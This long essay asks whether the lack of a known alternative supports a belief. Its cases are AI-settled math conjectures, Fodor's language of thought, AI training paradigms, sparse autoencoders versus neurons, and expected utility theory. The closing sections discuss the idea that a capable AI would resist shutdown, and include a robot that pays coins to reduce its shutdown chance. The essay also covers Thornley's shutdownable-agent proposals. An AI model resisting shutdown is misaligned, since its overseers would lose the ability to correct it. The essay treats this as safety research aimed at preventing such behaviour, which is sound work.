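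Two more of Gasarch's favourite conjectures were disproved in the same month, in much the same way. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. A known method takes about n² steps, and most computer scientists believed that no method could reduce the exponent. Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, it is twice as fast as the old method once n reaches 2^1,250. For finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, Anthropic reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mentions a similar result from OpenAI on the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. The standard method takes about n × log n steps, and the new one replaces log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999.

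Someone testing ideas on a real computer could never have noticed improvements like these, so decades of failure to find a better program were almost no evidence against them. As with the Higgs mechanism, a vaguer claim was safer. The failure was much better evidence that nobody can solve 3SUM much faster than n², and that belief has survived so far. Gasarch suggests conjecturing that the exponent can't go below 1.5, "at least until AI" finds a method that does.

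The lack of a known alternative may not remain a safe reason to think a method is correct. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) in about n^2.81 steps, instead of the n^3 the obvious method takes. By 1990 others had reduced the exponent to 2.376.

### What had experts expected?

Many researchers expected the exponent for matrix multiplication to go down to 2, even though they reduced it by less than 0.005 between 1990 and 2024. They had some reason to blame their methods for the slow progress, because in 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of variations on the leading technique could never get below about 2.31.

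OpenAI's model then found a different method for multiplying matrices, with an exponent as close to 2.25 as one likes. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists it among the results that OpenAI released on 6 October. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method does better, which Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Researchers were right that the failure to get below 2.37 did not mean that 2.37 was the limit, but 2.25 is closer to 2.37 than to the 2 they had hoped for.

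The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is another case where a long failure to find a counterexample had not persuaded experts that none existed. Under the conjecture, any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in December 2026. Michael Freedman and three colleagues had already written in 2010 that people believed the conjecture to be false. Topologists had possible counterexamples for over thirty years, but for most of that time they had no tool that could, even in principle, distinguish one of them from an ordinary sphere. They knew their search was very unlikely to succeed, so they were right to give its failure little weight.

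Other beliefs turned out to be true. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. A single zero off the line would disprove the hypothesis, and by 2020 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed by computer that the first 12 trillion or so are on it. Their search would have found any counterexample in its range, but it could not cover infinitely many zeros, and mathematicians had been misled before. The Mertens conjecture, which is also connected with the primes, holds for every number anyone has checked, but in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that it fails somewhere far beyond them.

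Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The 167 years without a proof had never been much of an argument against it. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported in May that hardly anyone was working on it. The written explanation of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), so a person would have had no chance of finding that proof. A much shorter version appeared five days later. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026), noted that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

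In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed what is now called the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture: for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of its data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. People had found savings that large for such questions only when the data had special structure. In November 2026, as Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the conjecture, which means that people had found no exceptions because there are none.

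They were also right about vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few points as possible in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. A simple method never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary, and in decades of trying nobody had found a fast method that guarantees, say, 1.99 times. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that no such method exists unless P = NP.

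### Counting the results

A list of striking cases has the same weakness here as in the history of science. djbinder (2026) made a more systematic count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in about six months of 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any one year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people obtained over the past decade.

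Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release. The release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given its model, and 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. These figures count against the idea that AI succeeds mostly by finding odd exceptions to what people believed.

These figures don't show that the experts' expectations were wrong a fifth of the time. The disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture counts as a counterexample, although many topologists had expected it. The matrix multiplication result surprised people, but it is a theorem, not a counterexample. The refutation of ETH consists of an algorithm and a proof that it works. Whether a result counts as a counterexample also depends on how the question is worded. The same construction is a counterexample to the claim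 that every smooth four-dimensional sphere is ordinary and a proof that an exotic one exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, remarks that the distinction between proving a conjecture and finding a counterexample "may be an illusion".

The share also covers only solved problems. Suppose that 10 of 100 conjectures are false, and that AI refutes eight of those and proves 32 of the 90 true ones. Counterexamples are then 20% of its results, although only 10% of the conjectures are false. The share would also be 20% if 40 conjectures were false and AI refuted eight of them and proved 32 of the other 60.

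Measuring how often the experts were wrong requires a record of what they expected before each result came out. Gasarch's note is one such record, and all three of the beliefs in it that AI tested were false. He also believed the unique games conjecture, so he gives his score as "1-for-4". But he left the note unpublished for two years and released it when it had become embarrassing, so it is not a fair sample. Someone could still measure experts' accuracy properly on the problems that remain open, by asking a few hundred specialists for probabilities now and waiting for the results.

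### How much is a human failure worth?

People working without AI have also shown that a few years without a counterexample can be very weak evidence. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed a way of exchanging secret keys over a public channel that they hoped would resist even quantum computers. A scheme based on it, SIKE, became a candidate for an American government standard. For eleven years nobody published a working attack against it. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published one in July 2022, weeks after the government had moved SIKE into the next round of its competition. Their program broke the version with the smallest standard key in about an hour on a single processor core.

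The attack used a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, well before SIKE existed. The cryptographers who studied the scheme were capable, but few knew that part of mathematics. They might have worked for another decade without finding the attack, while one person who knew the theorem and looked at the scheme might have broken it in its first year. There had also been a warning in 2017, when Christophe Petit showed that the extra information SIKE users reveal was enough to break some variants of the scheme.

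The results of 2026 suggest that something similar holds for a much larger and older search. Suppose you would give the claim that no method computes edit distance in n^1.99 steps a 50% probability if nobody had ever looked for one. People's failure to find such a method should raise that to 83% if you think they had an 80% chance of finding it had it existed, but only to 56% if you think they had a 20% chance. After ETH, 3SUM and shortest paths, the 20% estimate looks more realistic for claims that rule out even the smallest improvement at enormous sizes.

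The AI results do not show that human searches are worthless, because the conjectures still open in 2025 were the ones that people had failed to settle. Suppose that mathematicians had proposed 100 false conjectures over the years and refuted 90 of them. AI could then refute only the remaining ten, and someone who looked at just those ten would think that people had missed every false conjecture.

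Proof of even a weak limit is evidence that an obstacle exists, whereas a failed search may only show that the searchers lacked the right idea. For both vertex cover and 3SUM, decades of effort had brought no real improvement on a simple method. But by 2018 computer scientists had proved that no fast method for vertex cover could guarantee much less than 1.41 times the minimum unless P = NP. They had no such proof for 3SUM that applied to computers in general, and there was some evidence that suggested the simple method could be improved. In 2014 Allan Grønlund and Seth Pettie found a method slightly faster than n², though not by enough to lower the exponent.

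AI systems now produce failed searches of their own. OpenAI's model solved fewer than one in ten of its problems in the October batch, and Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ordinary use. If the model had a 10% chance of refuting a given false conjecture in that time, its failure would raise the probability that a conjecture is true from 56% to only about 59%. If the chance were 50%, the probability would rise to 72%. AI models also learn from what people have written, so they may overlook some of the same things we do. The best way to find out would be to test them on false conjectures whose refutations they have never seen and count how many they refute.

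## Have the standard ways of building and studying AI been replaced?

The AI systems that settled these problems are neural networks, which are made of simple connected units and learn from examples. Few people who studied the mind took such networks seriously in 1975, when Jerry Fodor published *The Language of Thought*. Fodor argued that people think in an inner language, whose symbols combine into sentences, and that the brain processes these sentences by rules, as a digital computer does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he reasoned that the only "remotely plausible" models of thinking were computational, and that all of them required such a language. Since a remotely plausible theory is better than none, he concluded, we were "provisionally committed" to it.

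The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes Fodor's argument as a reason to accept that the inner language exists. That conclusion is much stronger than a provisional commitment to the theory, which could mean just working with it until something better comes along. The lack of a rival was weak support for the stronger conclusion.

One alternative in 1975 was neural networks, though few people were working on them. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of artificial neurons in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt had published a network that could learn, the perceptron, in 1958. Then in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what perceptrons could not do, which helped to discourage funders. Another alternative was the idea that animals think with maps. Edward Tolman had suggested in 1948 that rats find their way using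 a map in the head, but most psychologists dismissed this until well into the 1970s.

You can find a neglected alternative by reading old papers, but finding an unconceived one requires a new idea. A person who says that no alternative is known when a neglected one exists either is mistaken or has already judged it hopeless. In the second case, the strength of the argument depends on how sound that judgement is.

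### From the only game to the best game

Neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, under the name connectionism, after researchers showed how to train networks with several layers. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain some basic features of thought. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. One would expect this if thoughts were sentences in the head, because both thoughts would have the same parts in a different order, but nothing about a network guarantees it. They made the same point about people's ability to think endlessly many new thoughts and to apply one kind of inference to any subject.

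Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent the parts of a thought as patterns of activity. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that these patterns change with context and so are not real parts. Both sides agreed that a network could in principle run a mental language, just as a computer chip can run a program.

The 1988 argument has proved a poor guide to what networks could learn to do. Today's language models are neural networks built without an inner language, and they can easily tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". One can still defend Fodor and Pylyshyn by saying that they wanted to know why people who can understand one of these sentences can always understand the other, which the success of language models doesn't explain. The models may also have learned something like a language of symbols during training.

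*The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) defends Fodor's language-of-thought theory without his original argument. It says the theory is not the only game in town "and never really was". The paper lists six properties that a language of thought tends to have and looks for them in vision, infants, animals and people's quick intuitive judgements. For example, the symbol for John should stay the same whether John loves someone or is loved. The paper also accepts that the mind uses images, maps and perhaps something like deep neural networks.

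Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also explain why the theory once seemed to have no rivals. Its defenders often counted any structured mental representation as part of a mental language. Every computational theory needs some kind of structure, so this definition included almost all of the theory's competitors. It was too broad, because images and maps also have structure and nobody would call them sentences.

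Calling the theory the best requires comparing it with others. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues offer a good deal of evidence for their comparison, but it could be wrong. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, examines three of the six properties and argues that the theory's predictions about each fit human thinking poorly. Psychologists still disagree about this, so it is too early to say that Fodor's theory of the mind has been replaced. But hand-written symbols and rules are clearly no longer the standard way to build AI.

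### Image recognition in 2012

Until 2012, most computer vision researchers hand-designed the procedures that turned a photograph into useful numbers, called features. A procedure might record the directions of the edges in each small patch of the photograph. A fairly simple learning program then used the features to guess what the photograph showed.

The main test was an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs learned from about 1.2 million photographs, then had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each new photograph belonged to. The best entry's error rate, the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong, was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network, which has many layers and learns its own features. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with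 26.2% for the next best team. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was 3.6%.

The successor, the convolutional network, had been around for decades. It checks every part of an image for the same small patterns. Kunihiko Fukushima described a network of this kind in 1980. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989, and banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques in the 1990s. In a 2011 competition, a Swiss group's network misread about 0.5% of German traffic signs, compared with about 1.2% for people.

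Neural networks had lacked enough labelled photographs and fast enough chips. A researcher who said in 2005 that hand-designed features gave the best results on ordinary photographs would have been right. But the poor results of networks up to then came from small networks trained on little data, so they were much weaker evidence about what large ones could do.

### Translation in 2017

By 2016 the standard method for machine translation was a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary. This makes training slow, because each step depends on the result of the one before. It also makes words that are far apart hard to connect.

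In June 2017 a team of mostly Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. A transformer has no running summary. Each word draws information directly from the other words, in proportion to how relevant they are. If s(i, j) is a learned score for how relevant word j is to word i, then the weight that word i gives to word j is

e^s(i, j) / [sum of e^s(i, k) over all words k]

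If three words score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%. The network can compute all these weights at once, so it makes much better use of modern chips.

On a standard English-to-German test scored by overlap with human translations, the transformer got 28.4. Google's best recurrent system, which combined several networks, had scored 26.3. The transformer was a single network that took three and a half days to train on eight chips.

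This successor was only partly known beforehand. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention, the weighting step, to a recurrent network. Someone who searched the literature in 2015 would not have found a transformer, and would have had to guess that attention could work without recurrence. In 2016, Google researchers used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Recurrent networks were also no longer the only option when the transformer appeared. A month earlier, Facebook researchers had reached 26.4 on the same test with convolutional networks.

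These cases are too few and too famous to show how often a neglected idea overturns a standard method. But they are a reason to ask, whenever someone says that nothing else works, which of the alternatives that failed before would still fail with today's data and chips.

### The case against today's default

The standard way to build AI is now gradient descent on large neural networks. These networks can have trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training algorithm measures the error in the network's output, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. To make a language model, developers first train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in trillions of words of text.

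Many researchers have doubted this is enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They had no agreed alternative, so they evidently did not see the lack of one as much evidence for the default. They could have been right about that even if they were wrong about scaling.

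Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gave one of the best arguments for doubt in *Foom & Doom* (2025). People invented language, mathematics and science with nobody to copy from, whereas language models get most of their abilities by imitating what people have written. Byrnes concludes that the brain learns in a different and more powerful way. He expects that once somebody works out how it does this, matching and then exceeding human abilities will take surprisingly little computing power.

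The difference in learning is large. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion pieces of words, more than 100,000 times as much. If Byrnes is right about the brain, then the brain is a working alternative to the default. The failure to build such an alternative would then show only that one is hard to find.

But the brain may be less different from standard AI systems than it looks. Evolution may have done much of the learning in advance, and some neuroscientists think the brain uses something close to gradient descent. The answer also depends on what one requires of an alternative, since a system could do most human intellectual work without learning as efficiently as a child.

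Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for its actions), raised a related objection in a 2025 interview. He complained that language models learn what a person would say instead of learning from the consequences of what they do, and that they stop learning once people start using them. LeCun thinks that predicting text will never lead to human-level intelligence, and wants systems to learn how the physical world works from sources such as video. But LeCun would still train neural networks by gradient descent, and Sutton's field relies on it heavily. Both want to replace only part of the standard approach, so their objections are weaker evidence against the whole of it than their reputation as sceptics suggests.

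By late 2026, AI systems built in the standard way had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and, with a mathematician's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is strong evidence that a network trained on human writing can do more than repeat what people already know.

It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, because mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check every step, and because solving a hard problem doesn't show that a system can learn from a few examples. Predictions that the default would soon stop improving were wrong, but a much better method may still exist, and today's systems may help to find it.

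### Is reinforcement learning a new paradigm?

The systems of 2026 differ from those of 2023 in more than scale. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, the leading developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common method, training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which they beat the average, and the steps in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the 0.25 by which they fall short. The model no longer needs a person's solution to imitate, which addresses part of Sutton's complaint.

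But the network is usually a transformer, and gradient descent still adjusts its weights. If a training paradigm is a general way of producing AI systems, this is a new version of the old one. Teams of agents depart even less from the old paradigm. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. In a team, many copies divide up a problem and check each other's work. Developers can train models to do this better, but a team can also consist of copies of an ordinary model.

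Developers therefore did need something else if "current approaches" in the survey meant training on ever more text, but not if it meant neural networks trained by gradient descent. The definition also greatly affects any estimate of how long the default will last. If changes arrive at random at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10r).

| What counts as the default | Period | Major changes | Chance of another within ten years, at the same rate |
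|---|---|---|---|
| The broad way of producing AI | 1956–2026 | 1: from hand-written rules to trained networks | 13% |
| The network design and training recipe | 2012–2026 | 3: transformers, general training on text before any specific task, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 88% |

Neither percentage is a serious forecast. A single change in 70 years is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates, which would put the 13% anywhere from under 1% to about 55%. Other people would also count the changes differently, and two of the three in the second row added to the earlier method without replacing it. Yudkowsky points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that progress in algorithms is much harder to measure than growth in computing power. Still, the table shows how two people can look at the same history and disagree completely about whether the default is stable. A safety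 technique that needs only a trained network is much more likely to remain usable than one that depends on this year's methods.

### Looking inside networks

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have also had a default. They want to break a network into parts that people can understand, partly to notice if a model is deceiving its users. The obvious parts are the neurons, units in certain layers that each produce a number, called an activation, for every piece of text. But Anthropic (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

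The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of many neurons. To separate the concepts again, researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations x and rewrites it as a list of features f, which is much longer but consists almost entirely of zeros. From f it then rebuilds an approximation x′ of the original activations. A common version learns to minimise

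|x − x′|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

No one had a list of a real model's true concepts to check the features against, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features were useful for detecting harmful requests. They compared the features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation. Some of the test requests used jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying) that were absent from both methods' training data.

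Given a harmful and a harmless request, the probe scored the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector based on a single feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

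The team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and guessed that the field had put too much effort into them. They still found the features useful for spotting flaws in data. For example, one of the best features for telling harmful requests from harmless ones turned out to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on such tasks with simpler methods.

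The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the test revealed more about the limits of interpretability in general than about autoencoders. That objection seems right for this one test. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the test was only one of several reasons, and that good uses for the tool should be easier to find if it were as good as people had hoped. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later got around the lack of a list of true features by using artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

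### The return to neurons

The failures of sparse autoencoders do not by themselves show that neurons are better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two directly by looking for the smallest set of parts that a model needs to match a verb to its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". To test a set, they fixed every other part at its average value and checked whether the model still gave "have" a higher probability than "has".

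Part of the case against neurons came from measuring their activations in the wrong place. Earlier comparisons had measured a layer's output, after the network had mixed its neurons' activations together. When Arora and colleagues measured the activations before this mixing, they needed about 100 times fewer parts. When they also used a better way of estimating each part's influence, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, as good as those from autoencoder features.

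In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped make the original case for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image network that seemed to spread the concept of a car over several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that they misread the circuit, because no later part of the network puts the car back together, and knows of no second published example.

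Cammarata estimates that in one modern language model about 90% of neurons have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how wrong the field was, since the models and the methods both changed. Many neurons that seem to do unrelated things may have grown from one job into another. One neuron, for instance, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

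The 90% figure is a preliminary estimate that depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in another model, and that model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

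Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron helps produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Judged by the texts that make it fire, this neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, but its output is the same in both cases.

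Critics have questioned how far these results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error, and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, but it means researchers have far more neurons to interpret in a large model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the results may depend on which texts researchers use, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. Such tests matter for safety because dangerous behaviour may appear only in unusual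 situations.

Neurons were a neglected alternative. Researchers had started with them, judged them hopeless on evidence that now looks thin, and built an elaborate substitute. Anyone who said in 2024 that there was no other way to break a network into parts would have been relying on that judgement. But neurons are not best for every purpose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than this kind of simple classifier in DeepMind's test.

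## Is expected utility the only sound theory of a rational agent?

Interpretability researchers can test their methods on existing networks. People who want to predict the behavior of AI systems far more capable than today's have no such systems to test, so many of them rely on a mathematical theory of how any sensible agent would choose, usually expected utility theory.

An agent that follows expected utility theory gives every outcome a number, called its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose an apple has a utility of 1, an orange 2 and three plums 1.5. A coin flip that pays an orange on heads and three plums on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so the agent would give up an apple to play.

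The best-known case for using expected utility theory in AI safety is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose choices don't fit the theory will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have left it better off by its own standards. He points to a large family of "coherence theorems" that all seem to lead to expected utility, and says the theory's "scattering of academic competitors" has nothing comparable. But he offers expected utility only as an "interim answer".

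If the argument works, we can learn something from it about systems that nobody has built. Developers will work hard to make AI capable, and a capable system won't keep throwing away things it wants, so from the outside it should look as if it is maximising the expected utility of some goal. Many people add that such a system would probably gather resources and resist shutdown, since both would help with almost any goal.

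### Paying a penny to end where you began

Suppose you prefer onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Someone is about to hand you a slice of mushroom pizza. You pay a penny to get pineapple instead. They offer to swap the pineapple for onion at no charge, and you accept. Then they offer to swap the onion for mushroom, and you accept that too. You now have the mushroom slice you would have had anyway and one penny less, so you would have done better to refuse every trade.

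Yudkowsky gives a similar argument for probabilities. Suppose you think a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. For one apple, someone offers you 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if tails. You value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so you accept and are certain to lose 0.2 apples.

Examples like these, which philosophers call money pumps, make a good case against circular preferences and probabilities that add up to more than one. They don't justify all of expected utility theory, and Yudkowsky says in a footnote that they are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not theorems.

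### What the theorems assume

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
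- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it gets the rest of the time.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reports that none of the usual theorems implies that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

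| Result | What it establishes | Is it about dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Satisfying the four axioms amounts to maximising expected utility | No |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Much the same, from other sets of axioms | No |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | No |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | Yes, but they restrict only beliefs, not preferences |
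| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | Yes, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to what Yudkowsky needs, and he names it as the real argument, but it applies only to agents that already satisfy completeness. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), but according to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three also assume completeness. The case for expected utility therefore depends heavily on whether an agent with incomplete preferences must end up worse off.

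### An agent that refuses to go backwards

An agent can choose between two things without ranking them, so completeness doesn't follow from the fact that an agent always has to do something. Suppose someone offers you either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose the egg. If you still prefer neither, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

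This seems to leave you open to a loss. Suppose you own the egg, and someone offers you the album for it. You have no preference, so you might accept. Then they offer you the egg back with a small scratch on it. You have no preference between the album and a scratched egg either, so you might accept that too. You would then own a scratched egg when you could have kept a perfect one.

Thornley's solution is never to choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. If you have given up the perfect egg, you refuse the scratched one and keep the album. This doesn't go against your preferences, because you didn't prefer the scratched egg to the album. According to Thornley, the rule protects an agent from every money pump aimed at completeness. Thornley also proves that following the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict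 preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can work out what it would do later.

After a commenter raised a problem like the one below, Thornley limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning the earlier option down. Suppose you turn down $10 for a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and someone then offers you $9 for it. Under the original rule, you should refuse, because $9 is worse than the $10 you turned down. But refusing would be silly, because the ticket is now worthless.

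Yudkowsky replied in the comments that if an agent has no preference between two things, he can swap them in whatever direction completes a money pump, since the agent won't object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule will object. Yudkowsky also compared such agents to rocks, which nobody can exploit because they want nothing. The comparison seems unfair to the owner of the egg, who wants many things and would always choose a perfect egg over a scratched one.

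Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, had a better reply. He pointed out that an agent which always acts consistently with its past choices will, after enough of them, look as if it had complete preferences. Once you have given up the egg and then refused the scratched one, an observer could conclude that you like the album more. Thornley accepts that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but says it might take a very long time or never happen. The difference between starting with a ranking and gradually settling into one matters for predictions about AI, because the ranking a system settles into may depend on what people offer it first.

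### Building a preference gap on purpose

The commenter habryka asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley has since proposed one, an AI system trained to prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. The proposal appears in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines this condition on preferences.

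Suppose a robot collects coins. It expects to get three if someone shuts it down early and nine if nobody does. It could spend one coin to cut the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10%. A robot that maximised the expected number of coins would do so, because its average would rise from 6 coins to 7.4. Now suppose the robot has a preference gap between short and long runs, and meets some further conditions that make it compare its options separately for each length. It doesn't pay, because paying would leave it with two coins instead of three in a short run, and eight instead of nine in a long one.

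Carissa Cullen and colleagues are trying to train agents like this in small grid worlds, where the agent collects coins and can press buttons that delay its shutdown. They use a reward that favours varying the length of the run, and they count an agent as perfectly neutral if it is equally likely to bring about every possible length. These agents are far simpler than the powerful system habryka asked about. But assuming that capable agents must have complete preferences means assuming that this approach will fail, and the theorems don't justify that.

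### Would a capable AI avoid such losses?

AI systems might depart from expected utility even if every departure could lead to a loss. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) breaks the argument that they won't into three premises and rejects all of them.

The first premise is that breaking any of the four axioms makes an agent exploitable, meaning that someone could offer it a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. Bales disagrees with Thornley and suspects that this is true of completeness, at least when the aim is only to model behaviour. But no one has given an argument that breaking continuity makes an agent exploitable. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some disaster, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. That may be excessive, but the agent does avoid a risk in return.

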